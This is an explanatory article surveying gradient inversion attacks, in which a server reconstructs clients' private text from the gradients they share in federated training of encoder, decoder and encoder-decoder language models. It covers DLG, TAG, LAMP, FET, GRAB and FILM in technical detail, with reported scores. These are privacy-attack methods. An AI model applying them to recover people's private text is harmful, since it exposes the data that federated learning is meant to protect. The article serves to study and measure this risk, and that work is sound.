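# Gradient inversion attacks on federated language models: how text reconstruction depends on encoder, decoder and encoder-decoder architectures

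## What does a client share in federated learning, and how do the three kinds of language model differ?

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or law firms. Each client uses its own data to work out how the shared model should change, then sends that change to a central server rather than the data itself. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method at Google, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, especially the text people type on them, including passwords and messages. Companies and researchers now also use federated learning to fine-tune large language models in fields such as law and healthcare (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026, *FEDSPY-LLM*).

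The change that a client sends depends on the client's text, and an attacker can sometimes work backwards from that change to the text, which researchers call gradient inversion. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) first showed it for text, using BERT, and later attacks have recovered whole batches of sentences word for word. How much they recover depends on what leaves the client's device, and it varies a good deal with the model's design, which determines how the words of a sentence can influence one another. BERT is encoder-only, GPT-2 and Llama are decoder-only, and T5 and BART are encoder-decoder models.

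### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. In each round, the server sends the model's current weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to a random fraction of the clients. Each chosen client runs its own examples through the model and computes a loss, a single number that is large when the model's predictions are bad. From the loss it computes a gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. The gradient therefore has one entry per weight. The base version of BERT has about 110 million weights (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018), and a client may compute a gradient of that size from one ten-word sentence.

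In the simplest protocol, FedSGD, the client sends this gradient to the server, which averages what it receives and takes one step:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the weights at round $t$, $g_k$ for client $k$'s average gradient over its $n_k$ examples, $n$ for the total number of examples across all clients, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the step size. The server needs only the sum to compute this update, but attack papers usually assume that it can read each $g_k$ separately. This is true unless the clients add a cryptographic protocol that hides the individual terms.

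One gradient usually covers several sentences, and the number of sentences is the batch size, $B$. The length of the longest sentence, $P$, and the total number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the batch, $b$, also matter for nearly every attack. A client with eight sentences of twelve tokens each has $B = 8$, $P = 12$ and $b = 96$, and it sends one gradient that mixes the contributions of all eight sentences.

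Sending an update in every step is slow when clients are phones on a home connection, so McMahan and colleagues proposed a second protocol, FedAvg. The client splits its data into small batches, updates its own copy of the model after each one, goes through the data several times, and only then sends back the resulting weights. A client with 16 sentences, small batches of four and ten passes takes 40 steps before it sends anything. The server still has the weights it sent out, so it can subtract:

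$$w_t - w^k = \eta \left( g^{(1)} + g^{(2)} + \dots + g^{(40)} \right)$$

The weight difference is a sum of 40 gradients. The client computed each gradient on slightly different weights, and the server has only the first set of weights. With a single local step over all the data, the difference is $\eta$ times the FedSGD gradient.

Local steps make the text only slightly harder to recover at ordinary fine-tuning settings. People fine-tune language models with very small learning rates, so the weights barely move during a few steps and the sum of the gradients stays close to the gradient of one large batch. *LAMP* (Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2022) tested this on BERT with a client that took four steps on one sentence each, at a learning rate of 0.00005. The attack recovered about as many words as it did from one FedSGD gradient over four sentences (a word overlap of 66.5 against 66.2,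 out of 100). *DAGER* (2024) introduced a search attack on transformer gradients and tested it on GPT-2 with the 40-step client above. The attack recovered about 95% of the client's words at a learning rate of 0.0001, and 84% at five times that rate.

Even one full gradient of a large language model is a lot to send, so many federated systems use LoRA, which freezes a layer's weights $W$ and trains a correction $\Delta W = A_1A_2$, where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are narrow matrices with a small shared inner dimension $r$. The client then sends only the gradients for $A_1$ and $A_2$.

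### What the server knows

The standard attacker in this literature is an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol and sends out the correct model but tries to infer the client's text from the update it receives. Meerza and colleagues add that someone eavesdropping on the channel could carry out the same attack.

Such a server lacks the client's text but has nearly everything else, including the architecture, the weights at the start of the round, the vocabulary, and the table that turns words into vectors. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) also counts the handling of word positions and the normalisation steps among the known parts. The server can therefore run any sentence through the client's exact model, compute the resulting gradient, and compare it with the one the client sent. Trying every sentence is infeasible, because GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000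 tokens gives roughly $10^{47}$ possible ten-token sequences, so the attacks all use ways to avoid an exhaustive search.

Individual attacks often give the server a little more information. Balunović and colleagues assume that it knows each sentence's length and label (for instance, whether a film review is positive). They argue that an attacker without this information could run the attack for each possibility. This argument is reasonable for small batches and two classes, but it gets weaker as batches grow.

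A malicious server can go further and tamper with the model it sends to clients. *Decepticons* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) showed that tampered weights in an ordinary transformer can make the returned gradients expose the text. The attacks in the following sections assume no such tampering.

McMahan and colleagues anticipated some of this risk in a footnote. They noted that if a model's input is a plain list of the words present, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. They thought large dense networks would be harder to attack, but that attacks were still possible. Federated learning alone provides no formal privacy guarantee.

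### From words to vectors

Suppose that a client's private text is the sentence "police killed the gunman", an example from Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, and that each word is one token. Every language model discussed here is a transformer, a type of network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for translation. A transformer first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers from a table with one row per vocabulary entry. The length of this list, called the hidden dimension, $d$, is 768 for the base versions of BERT and GPT-2, and 4,096 for the seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2. The sentence becomes a matrix $Z$ with four rows and $d$ columns, and a whole batch becomes a matrix with $b$ rows.

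The embeddings alone carry no information about order, and attention, the operation described below, treats its input as an unordered set, so the model needs a separate signal for position. BERT adds a learned position vector to each embedding, so "police" as the first word and "police" as the fourth enter the first layer as different vectors. The original transformer added fixed patterns of sines and cosines, which Vaswani and colleagues found to work about as well as learned vectors. T5 instead adds a learned number to each attention score, based on the distance between the two tokens (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*). Llama's rotary scheme also works inside attention. In T5 and Llama, "police" therefore enters the first layer as the same vector wherever it stands, and word order affects the model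 only through attention. An attacker can learn both a word and its place from a vector that already includes position.

### Attention and its mask

From $Z$ the model computes three new matrices by multiplying with three weight matrices that it has learned:

$$Q = ZW_Q, \qquad K = ZW_K, \qquad V = ZW_V$$

Each token thus gets a query (its row in $Q$), a key (its row in $K$) and a value (its row in $V$). Attention combines them:

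$$\mathrm{Attn}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)V$$

In the row for "killed", the token's query forms a dot product with the key of each of the four tokens, which gives four scores. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing with the width of the vectors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without this division, almost all the weight could fall on one token early in training and leave the gradients badly scaled. The mask $M$ then adds 0 to a score if "killed" may attend to that token, and $-\infty$ if it may not. The softmax turns the four scores into nonnegative weights that sum to one, and a score of $-\infty$ becomes a weight of exactly zero. The new vector for "killed" is the weighted average of the four value vectors.

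Real models split attention into several parallel heads, each with its own narrower queries, keys and values of width $d_k$, and divide the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$. The original transformer had eight heads of width 64. Some attack papers, including *DAGER*, write the mask as a matrix of zeros and ones that multiplies the scores. Taken literally, this would not hide anything, because a score of zero still gets a positive weight after the softmax, so the mask is better understood in its additive form.

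After attention, a small feed-forward network transforms each position separately. The two steps make up a block, and BERT's base version has twelve blocks. Fowl and colleagues point out that attention is the only place where information passes from one token to another, and that the attention operation has no weights of its own. The weights are in matrices such as $W_Q$, which act on one token at a time. The gradient for $W_Q$ is a $d \times d$ matrix however many tokens the client had, and it sums the contributions of all of them. The mask determines which other tokens have already influenced a given vector.

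### Three architectures

In an encoder-only model every token attends to every other token in the sentence. The mask does nothing except keep out padding (the filler that brings short sentences up to the length of the longest) and keep the sentences of a batch apart. In a decoder-only model each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. For the four words of the example, the encoder's mask is a four-by-four matrix of zeros. The decoder's mask, with one row for each attending word, is

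$$M_{\text{decoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&-\infty&-\infty&-\infty\\ 0&0&-\infty&-\infty\\ 0&0&0&-\infty\\ 0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix is the causal mask. If "suspect" replaces "gunman", the decoder's vectors for "police", "killed" and "the" stay the same in every layer, because the mask keeps information in the fourth position from reaching them. In the encoder, which has bidirectional context, all four vectors change from the first block onward.

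The names "encoder" and "decoder" come from the original Transformer, a translation model that had both parts. Devlin and colleagues note that writers often call the bidirectional version an encoder, and the left-to-right version a decoder because it can generate text. They built the base version of BERT to the same size as OpenAI's first GPT model, and describe the two architectures as nearly identical apart from the attention mask. Comparing BERT with GPT therefore isolates the effect of the mask fairly well, though the two models were also pre-trained on different tasks.

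An encoder-decoder model needs two texts, a source text and a target text. Raffel and colleagues give the pair "That is good." and "Das ist gut." for translation into German. The encoder processes the source with bidirectional context, so "That", "is" and "good" all attend to one another. The decoder processes the target under a causal mask, so "ist" attends to "Das" and to itself. Each decoder block then has an extra step between its self-attention and its feed-forward network, called cross-attention:

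$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_{\text{target}}\,K_{\text{source}}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_{\text{source}}$$

In cross-attention, the queries come from the target positions, and the keys and values come from the encoder's output for the source. No causal mask applies, so the target word "ist" attends to every word of the source, "That is good." The vector for a target word depends on the earlier target words and the entire source, but the vector for a source word never depends on the target text. Both texts may be private. If a hospital trains a model to summarise case notes, the notes are the source and the summaries are the target, and either could be useful to an attacker.

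| Architecture | Who attends to whom | Examples | Usual training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-only | every token to every token | BERT | classification, filling in hidden words |
| Decoder-only | each token to itself and earlier tokens | GPT-2, Llama | next-token prediction |
| Encoder-decoder | source: all to all; target: itself and earlier tokens, plus the whole source | T5, BART | sequence-to-sequence |

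The training task determines where the loss comes from, and so what the gradient contains. For classification, BERT puts a special token in front of the sentence, and a final layer turns that token's last vector into a label, such as "positive" or "negative". For next-token prediction, the loss has a term at nearly every position. For example, the model should predict "killed" after "police", "the" after "killed", and "gunman" after "the". The last word is only a prediction target and never enters the model as input, so the DAGER attack, which recovers inputs, falls slightly short of a perfect score on this task. In sequence-to-sequence training, the model predicts each target word from the source and the correct earlier target words. BERT's pre-training task hides 15% of the tokens and has the model predict them. The first text recovery in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* used this task.

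These pairings of architecture and task are not fixed. Much of the evidence on GPT-2 comes from classification, partly to allow comparison with BERT and partly because classification is thought to be harder for the attacker. Balunović and colleagues argue that predicting hidden words gives the attacker strictly more information than a single yes-or-no label does. T5 can also classify text, by generating the label as a word such as "entailment". The source then contains all the private text, and the target contains little for an attack to recover.

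### Scoring a reconstruction

Attack papers measure success with ROUGE, a family of scores that Lin designed for comparing automatic summaries with human ones. ROUGE-1 counts the single words of the original that appear in the reconstruction, and ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the sentence. Lin defined ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 as recall, the share of the original that the candidate contains. Attack papers commonly report F-scores, which also penalise extra words. Recall and F-score are equal when the two texts have the same length. All scores here run from 0 to 100.

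With "police killed the gunman" as the original, four imperfect reconstructions would score as follows.

| Reconstruction | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| gunman the killed police | 100 | 0 | 25 |
| the gunman killed police | 100 | 33 | 50 |
| the gunman police killed | 100 | 67 | 50 |
| police killed a gunman | 75 | 33 | 75 |

ROUGE-1 is perfect for the first row, which is gibberish, and for the second, which is a good English sentence with the opposite meaning. The last row has almost exactly the right meaning but the lowest ROUGE-1 of the four. A high ROUGE-1 shows that the attacker has the bag of tokens, meaning the words without their order or assignment to sentences. That alone can be harmful when one of the words is a surname or a diagnosis. The attacker must still find the order, and four different words have 24 possible orders while twelve have about 479 million.

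Real reconstructions can also contain most of the right words in the wrong order. Given the gradient of a film review that read "a well-made and often lovely depiction of the mysteries of friendship", the 2021 attack TAG produced "the friendship taken and lovely a made often depiction of well mysteries". Balunović and colleagues tested TAG on BERT with 100 sentences from CoLA, a collection of short example sentences from linguistics books. TAG scored 78.9 for ROUGE-1 but only 10.2 for ROUGE-2, so ROUGE-1 alone would make the attack look much more successful than it was.

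A one-word sentence contains no word pairs, and the software used in the DAGER experiments gives it a ROUGE-2 score of zero. SST-2, a set of film-review snippets, includes some single words, so DAGER scores only 86 on ROUGE-2 there for GPT-2 with one sentence per batch, even though it recovered every sentence exactly.

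## How do DLG, TAG and LAMP rebuild text by matching gradients?

In a gradient-matching attack, the server starts from random input, computes the gradient it produces, and repeatedly adjusts the input to bring that gradient closer to the client's. DLG introduced the method in 2019, and TAG (2021) and LAMP (2022) adapted it to text. All three now serve mainly as baselines. The more recent FET and GRAB still match gradients, but they find word order differently and make different assumptions about the client's training.

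### The common objective

A vocabulary has nothing halfway between "police" and "gunman", so an attack cannot move gradually from one word to the other. It can move gradually between their embeddings. The attacker therefore fills a matrix $x'$ with random numbers, one row for each token of the unknown text, and treats it as an embedded sentence. If the label is unknown, the attacker also makes up a dummy label $y'$. It runs both through the client's model, computes the gradient, and looks for

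$$x^*, y^* = \arg\min_{x',\,y'} \; D\big(\nabla_W \mathcal{L}(x', y'),\; g\big)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient the client sent, $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, $W$ denotes the model's weights, and $D$ measures the distance between two gradients. Unlike training, the attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the text. At the end, the attacker replaces each row of $x^*$ with the token whose embedding is nearest.

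The distance $D$ is computed from gradients, so each step that minimizes it requires second derivatives, and the model must be smooth enough to have them. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* had to replace the usual activation function with a smoother one for its image experiments, but BERT's activation function is already smooth.

Text is harder to reconstruct than images. *TAG* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) points out that a token has far more possible values than a pixel, about 30,000 in BERT's vocabulary. A face is still recognizable with some wrong pixels, but a small error in recovering a token usually produces an unrelated word. The sensitive part of a text may also be a single name or date, which the attacker has to recover exactly.

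Word order is a separate problem because BERT's position vectors often affect the gradient much less than the tokens do. The right words in the wrong order can therefore produce a gradient close to the client's, so the optimiser can reduce the mismatch only slightly by reordering them. This is why the early attacks score much better on ROUGE-1 than on ROUGE-2.

### DLG

DLG uses the simplest distance, the sum of squared differences between the two gradients:

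$$D = \lVert \nabla W' - \nabla W \rVert^2$$

where $\nabla W'$ is the dummy gradient and $\nabla W$ the client's. The attack draws its dummy inputs and labels from a normal distribution and updates them together, so it does not need to know the labels. It does need a fixed number of rows, which amounts to knowing the length.

The text experiment used a BERT model with random weights and three sentences from a machine learning conference's website. The attack ran for 100 iterations. It started with unrelated word pieces, had recovered fragments such as "annual conference" after 20 iterations, and had nearly the whole text after 30. The paper reports no average scores for text. Random weights are also unusual, because most clients fine-tune a pretrained model.

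DLG was less effective on batches than on single examples. Swapping two examples in a batch leaves the average gradient unchanged, so a batch of $N$ examples has $N!$ equally good solutions, and the optimiser converged very slowly. Updating one example at a time helped, but in experiments with small images the attack still worked only up to a batch size of eight.

Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) report in *iDLG* that DLG also had difficulty converging and did not consistently find the right labels. They showed that for a single example, the attacker can read the label directly from the gradient if the model uses the standard cross-entropy loss. The gradient of that loss with respect to the score for class $c$ is $p_c - y_c$, where $p_c$ is the predicted probability and $y_c$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, so only the true class gives a negative number. In a batch, these numbers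 are averaged across examples, and Feng, Ma and colleagues (2024) note in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* that the method then shows which labels occur, but not how often or in which sentences.

### TAG

Deng and colleagues observed that, in a model whose weights follow a normal distribution, most gradient entries are close to zero and a few are large. Under a squared distance, the large entries take over. A mismatch of 0.1 counts 10,000 times as much as a mismatch of 0.001, although it is only 100 times as big. TAG therefore adds the sum of absolute differences, the L1 norm:

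$$D = \lVert \nabla W' - \nabla W \rVert^2 + \alpha(\nabla W)\, \lVert \nabla W' - \nabla W \rVert_1$$

The factor $\alpha(\nabla W)$ shrinks with depth, so the layers nearest the input get the most weight. Like DLG, the attack updates dummy inputs and labels together and does not need the true labels. It takes up to 1,000 steps per sentence.

TAG scored about 2.7 times as high as DLG on ROUGE-2 and 1.5 times as high on ROUGE-1 in a test on 100 sentences from CoLA and RTE, which has longer passages from news and Wikipedia. TAG's absolute scores were still low. The table gives averages over CoLA, SST-2 and RTE for BERT and for TinyBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate it.

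| Model | Layers | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Seconds per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 4 | 27.1 | 3.1 | 503 |
| TinyBERT | 6 | 35.0 | 6.5 | 526 |
| BERT base | 12 | 42.0 | 7.8 | 1,279 |
| BERT large | 24 | 48.7 | 15.0 | 1,673 |

The TAG paper's best-known figure, recovery of 88.9% of tokens, comes from one sentence in which TAG recovered eight of nine tokens. The figure is a recover rate, which uses the best result from any step of the attack. A real attacker could not tell which step was best without the original text to compare against.

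Deng and colleagues also tested TAG under different conditions on the six-layer TinyBERT. On CoLA, it recovered 48.8% of tokens from a pre-trained model and 34.1% from one with random weights. It recovered less from texts of more than 50 words (22.7%). With a vocabulary of 21,128 tokens it recovered 54.6%, compared with 34.1% for BERT's 30,522. Fowl and colleagues attribute the lower recovery with a larger vocabulary to the labels, which are harder to optimise when there are more of them. That explanation fits next-word prediction, where every token is a possible label, but CoLA has only two labels. The smaller vocabulary also came from a Chinese version of BERT, which probably splits English sentences differently, so the test changed more than the vocabulary's size.

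The TAG experiments include a tiny encoder-decoder model, which the paper calls "Transformer", with two encoder layers, one decoder layer and a hidden dimension of 100. The evidence on it is a loss curve and two sample sentences from the web. From a sentence beginning "We are monitoring the ongoing global pandemic and will update", TAG produced "We monitoring the the global pandemic and will and update". This shows that some text leaks from such a model, but not whether it leaks more or less than BERT. Deng and colleagues also mistakenly describe BERT, an encoder, as "decoder only". TAG's results therefore include no decoder-only model, and all their average scores come from encoders.

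### LAMP

LAMP, an attack by Balunović and colleagues, addresses word order directly. It alternates between continuous steps, which adjust the dummy embeddings as DLG and TAG do, and discrete steps, which rearrange the tokens and keep a new arrangement if it scores better.

The continuous part uses one of two distances. One is TAG's combination, with the same $\alpha$ for every layer. The other is the cosine distance, which compares the directions of two gradients and ignores their size:

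$$\mathcal{L}_{\cos} = 1 - \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l} \frac{g_i \cdot g'_i}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g'_i\rVert}$$

Here $g_i$ and $g'_i$ are the client's and the dummy gradients for layer $i$, and $l$ is the number of layers. Balunović and colleagues noticed that the dummy embeddings tended to grow longer during optimisation, so they added a penalty on the gap between the average length of the dummy embeddings and that of the real embeddings in the vocabulary. The matching distance and the penalty together make up the reconstruction loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$.

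The discrete part proposes random changes to the order. It may swap two tokens, move one token, move a run of tokens, or move the beginning of the sentence to the end. LAMP accepts a new order $x'$ in place of $x$ if

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}(x') + \alpha_{\text{lm}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{lm}}(t') \;<\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}(x) + \alpha_{\text{lm}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{lm}}(t)$$

where $t$ and $t'$ are the nearest tokens to each embedding. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{lm}}$ measures how unlikely GPT-2 finds the text, averaged per token. Balunović and colleagues call it perplexity, though strictly it is the logarithm of perplexity. Their example is the pair "weather is nice." and "nice weather is.", which may give similar gradients. GPT-2 finds the first far more likely, so LAMP chooses it.

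A full run on BERT base starts by drawing 500 random sets of embeddings, keeping the best, and trying 500 reorderings of it. It then alternates 75 continuous steps with 200 proposed reorderings until it has taken 2,000 continuous steps. The attack assumes the labels and sentence lengths are known. All its targets were BERT models fine-tuned to sort sentences into two classes. The next table gives ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores for reconstructing one sentence at a time on BERT base. Rotten Tomatoes contains film-review sentences of roughly 14 to 27 words, while most CoLA sentences have fewer than ten.

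| Dataset | DLG | TAG | LAMP (cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 59.3 / 7.7 | 78.9 / 10.2 | 89.6 / 51.9 |
| SST-2 | 65.4 / 17.7 | 75.6 / 18.9 | 88.8 / 56.9 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 38.6 / 1.4 | 60.3 / 3.5 | 64.7 / 16.3 |

LAMP improved word order far more than word recovery. Its ROUGE-2 on CoLA is five times TAG's, though even LAMP gets few word pairs right on the longer reviews. These scores also depend somewhat on which sentences are tested. Over ten other samples of 100 CoLA sentences, LAMP's ROUGE-2 averaged 48.4 with a standard deviation of 5.5.

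Balunović and colleagues removed parts of the attack to see which ones mattered. Without GPT-2, the reordering steps gave a ROUGE-2 of 26.6 on CoLA, slightly worse than no reordering (29.6). Doing all the reordering at the end gave 28.6. The gain therefore depends on the language model and on alternating the two kinds of step, which lets a better order improve the next round of embeddings. The language model favours ordinary phrasing, so it probably helps little with phone numbers or passwords.

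The choice of distance mattered most on models already fine-tuned for two epochs, whose gradients are smaller. On these models, the cosine version scored 85.8 on ROUGE-1 for CoLA, compared with 40.3 for the version with TAG's distance.

LAMP also reversed one of the main findings of Deng and colleagues' TAG paper, that smaller models leak less. LAMP's ROUGE-1 score was 93.9 on the six-layer TinyBERT and 89.6 on BERT base, while TAG scored 43.9 and 78.9 in the same experiment. TAG's ranking of the models reflected how well TAG could optimise on each. Comparing architectures using one weak attack can mislead in the same way. For example, TAG and LAMP both score lower on GPT-2 than on BERT, but this may not mean that GPT-2 leaks less.

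### Searching over tokens directly

A good embedding does not always map to the right word, and small errors can ruin the reconstructed text. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Inversion Attack in Federated Learning*, therefore stopped optimising embeddings. Their attack, FET, tries token sequences directly and compares the gradients they produce.

FET first narrows its search by using the gradient to find which tokens the text contains and how long it is. A client that trains its embedding table sends a gradient with non-zero rows only for the tokens in its text. In models with learned position vectors, such as BERT, the non-zero rows of the position table's gradient also give the length.

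The attack then searches for the token order with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of 100 candidate sequences and combines and mutates the best ones for up to 100 generations. If the result is still not exact, FET tries every sequence it can reach by swapping two tokens, shifting one, or replacing one, then moves to the best of these. It repeats this up to 20 times and records the sequences it has visited so that it does not return to them.

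FET compares only the gradient of the final layer, which turns the sentence's vector into a label. For a single sentence this gradient is $(p - y)h^\top$, where $p$ holds the predicted probabilities, $y$ the true label and $h$ the vector that enters the last layer. Matching it mostly means finding a sentence that gives the same $h$. In BERT, $h$ depends on every word and its position, so the attack can use this one vector to check the whole sentence. Using only the final layer also saves time, because the attack doesn't need to compute gradients for the layers below. On the six-layer TinyBERT, matching all layers recovered 96% of CoLA sentences exactly in an average of 115 seconds, while matching only the last layer recovered 90% in 43 seconds.

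Gao and colleagues counted how often each attack recovered a sentence exactly, on 100 sentences per dataset.

| Model and dataset | TAG | LAMP | FET |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT (6 layers), CoLA | 0% | 26% | 90% |
| BERT base, CoLA | 3% | 23% | 62% |
| BERT large, CoLA | 3% | 10% | 45% |
| TinyBERT (6 layers), Rotten Tomatoes | 0% | 1% | 24% |
| BERT base, Rotten Tomatoes | 0% | 2% | 6% |

The comparison favours FET because FET extracts the words from the embedding gradient and LAMP does not. If the client freezes its embedding table, as many fine-tuning setups allow, FET no longer has its word list or its starting point. Balunović and colleagues designed LAMP for clients that freeze both word and position embeddings.

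Without GPT-2, LAMP could not find the right word order from gradients, but FET reached a ROUGE-2 of 93.4 on CoLA with TinyBERT without using a language model. This is probably because LAMP reorders approximate embeddings, whose remaining errors hide the small change in the gradient that comes from a better order. FET inserts exact embeddings, so the gradient distance falls to zero at the right order. An encoder's gradient does reflect word order, at least for one short sentence, but the earlier attacks were too imprecise to detect it.

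### Dropout and frozen embeddings

Most of these experiments also assume that the client trains without dropout. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, commonly a tenth, to keep the model from memorising its data. The client then computes its gradient with some units switched off, and the server does not know which ones. Feng and colleagues inspected the earlier attacks and found that the code usually disabled dropout. They also list trainable embeddings among LAMP's settings, although Balunović and colleagues state that LAMP assumes frozen ones. This disagreement matters when comparing results, because training the embeddings may help an attack even if it never uses their gradients directly.

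Their attack, GRAB, makes the unknown pattern of dropped units, $\Psi$, another variable to solve for:

$$\arg\min_{x',\,y',\,\Psi} \; D\big(\nabla_W \mathcal{L}_{\Psi}(x', y'),\; g\big)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\Psi}$ is the loss of the model with those units switched off. A unit is really either on or off, but GRAB lets each entry of $\Psi$ take any value between 0 and 1 so it can adjust the pattern in small steps alongside the embeddings. The distance is the same as TAG's, but with one $\alpha$ for all layers.

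To recover word order, GRAB converts its embeddings to tokens and runs a beam search, which keeps several partial solutions at once. At each position in the sentence, it tries every recovered token and keeps the four versions whose gradients match best. Padding counts as a token, so a sentence can become shorter during the search. The attacker then needs no labels, only the length of the longest sentence in the batch. Since GRAB needs no auxiliary language model, it can also attack RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with a different vocabulary that LAMP's released code does not support.

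Feng and colleagues tested GRAB with frozen embeddings and active dropout, on 64 sentences per dataset. On CoLA, with BERT base and one sentence at a time, LAMP scored 75.9 on ROUGE-1 and 36.4 on ROUGE-2, while GRAB scored 87.7 and 64.3. GRAB's scores fell to 76.9 and 49.5 when it did not learn the dropout pattern. Learning the pattern mattered more in larger models, which have more dropout layers. On RoBERTa large, GRAB's ROUGE-1 was 74.1 with the learned pattern and 7.1 without it.

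GRAB performed about as well when the attacker didn't know the labels or sentence lengths. For batches of two sentences, its ROUGE-1 was 79.3 when the attacker knew the labels and lengths and 80.7 when it knew neither. On a ten-class task with unknown labels, it scored 85.3 for single sentences.

Dropout did not hinder GRAB, and the attack did better with it in larger batches. With 32 CoLA sentences in a batch, ROUGE-1 was 54.9 with dropout on and embeddings frozen, and 31.9 with dropout off and embeddings trainable. The extra variables that dropout adds may help the optimiser leave a poor solution, but this is uncertain because the two settings also differ in whether the embeddings are trainable.

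In *Gradient Inversion of Text-Modal Data in Distributed Learning*, Ye, Luo and colleagues (2025) first use the transformer's structure to reconstruct the labels, then match gradients from the shallow layers to the deep ones. TAG had already given the early layers more weight, but it matched all layers at once. Ye and colleagues report that their attack clearly outperforms earlier methods on models such as BERT and GPT.

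### What the approach costs

Each step of a gradient-matching attack runs the whole model forwards and backwards to get the dummy gradient, then differentiates through the backward run to find out how to change the input. LAMP takes 2,000 such steps on BERT base. It also computes a gradient for each reordering it considers and each random start, which adds more than 6,000 gradients for one sentence. GRAB runs up to 10,000 continuous steps. Feng and colleagues ran the older attacks for the same number of steps, but those attacks stopped improving at around their usual 2,000 to 2,500.

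Balunović and colleagues needed 8 to 16 hours on one graphics card to attack 100 sentences on BERT base or TinyBERT, or roughly five to ten minutes per sentence. On BERT large, LAMP took about 50 hours, or half an hour per sentence. That is feasible for an attacker interested in one client, but attacking thousands of clients in every round would take far more computing time.

Trying many random starts did not consistently improve LAMP's reconstructions. Choosing the best of 500 starts instead of using one raised its ROUGE-2 on CoLA from 48.1 to 51.9 but lowered it on SST-2 from 60.8 to 56.9. Both changes are within the variation between samples of sentences.

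All of these attacks reconstruct text less accurately as batches grow. The table shows the ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores on CoLA reported in each attack's own paper. The models and settings differ between papers, so the scores are best compared within each row.

| Attack and model | 1 sentence | 2 sentences | 4 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMP (TAG's distance), BERT base | 87.5 / 47.5 | 78.0 / 31.4 | 66.2 / 21.8 |
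| FET, TinyBERT (6 layers) | 99.0 / 93.4 | 69.0 / 55.8 | 55.7 / 23.1 |
| GRAB, BERT base with dropout | 87.7 / 64.3 | 79.3 / 53.2 | 75.2 / 43.9 |

FET declines fastest, with its exact recovery rate dropping from 90% for one sentence to 7% for two and zero for four, because the attack must also work out which sentence each word belongs to. GRAB declines more slowly, to a ROUGE-1 of 54.9 for 32 sentences and 39.7 for 128. The scoring may partly explain this slower decline. Feng and colleagues compare each original with every reconstructed sentence in the batch and keep the highest score, and in a batch of 128 some reconstruction will usually share a few common words with the original. LAMP's code compares sentences by their place in the batch, which is too strict because the attacker cannot know their order.

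The decline can occur even when the gradient has enough information to recover the text, because the search becomes harder. Eight sentences of twelve tokens give the attacker $96 \times 768 = 73{,}728$ unknown numbers in BERT base, while the gradient has about 110 million entries. Many of those entries are redundant, but the margin is large. If dropout is off, the client's real text gives a distance of exactly zero, so an attack that ends with a different text and a larger distance has stopped at a wrong answer that small changes could not improve. Each additional sentence adds more such wrong answers, including ones in which two sentences have swapped some words.

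## How do FILM and DAGER find the words by search?

Search attacks check or rank each candidate from a finite vocabulary, whereas gradient matching adjusts a dummy text in small steps. FILM gets a list of words from the gradient of the embedding table, then uses a language model to arrange them into a sentence. DAGER checks tokens, then whole sentences, against the gradients of the attention weights instead of the embedding table's gradient.

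### The word list in the embedding gradient

Let $E_v$ be the embedding table's row for token $v$, $s_i$ the token at position $i$ of the batch, and $e_i$ the embedding that enters the model there. Row $v$ affects the loss only through the positions that hold $v$, so

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial E_v} = \sum_{i:\, s_i = v} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_i}$$

If $v$ never occurs, the sum has no terms and the row is zero. Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models*, give the example "My dog ran", which produces only three non-zero rows. Their attack, FILM, starts by listing the non-zero rows, as FET does, and reads the length of the longest sentence from the position table.

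This list does not show how often each word occurs. An attacker could estimate that from the size of each row's gradient, which Fowl and colleagues found is roughly proportional to the word's frequency. FILM doesn't use this estimate and compensates in the next step.

### Building a sentence with the client's own model

FILM builds a sentence from left to right, using the language model that the clients are training. It starts with the listed words that begin with a capital letter. At each step it extends every partial sentence with words from the list and keeps the highest-scoring results, until the sentences reach 40 words. Gupta and colleagues found that keeping about 32 partial sentences gave the best balance of quality and cost. The score is

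$$\log P_\theta(x) - \rho\, R(x)$$

where $P_\theta(x)$ is the model's probability for the partial sentence $x$, $R(x)$ counts repeated word pairs, and $\rho$ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the search tends to produce repetitive text. With it, Gupta and colleagues found that FILM did almost as well as an attacker who knew how often each word occurred.

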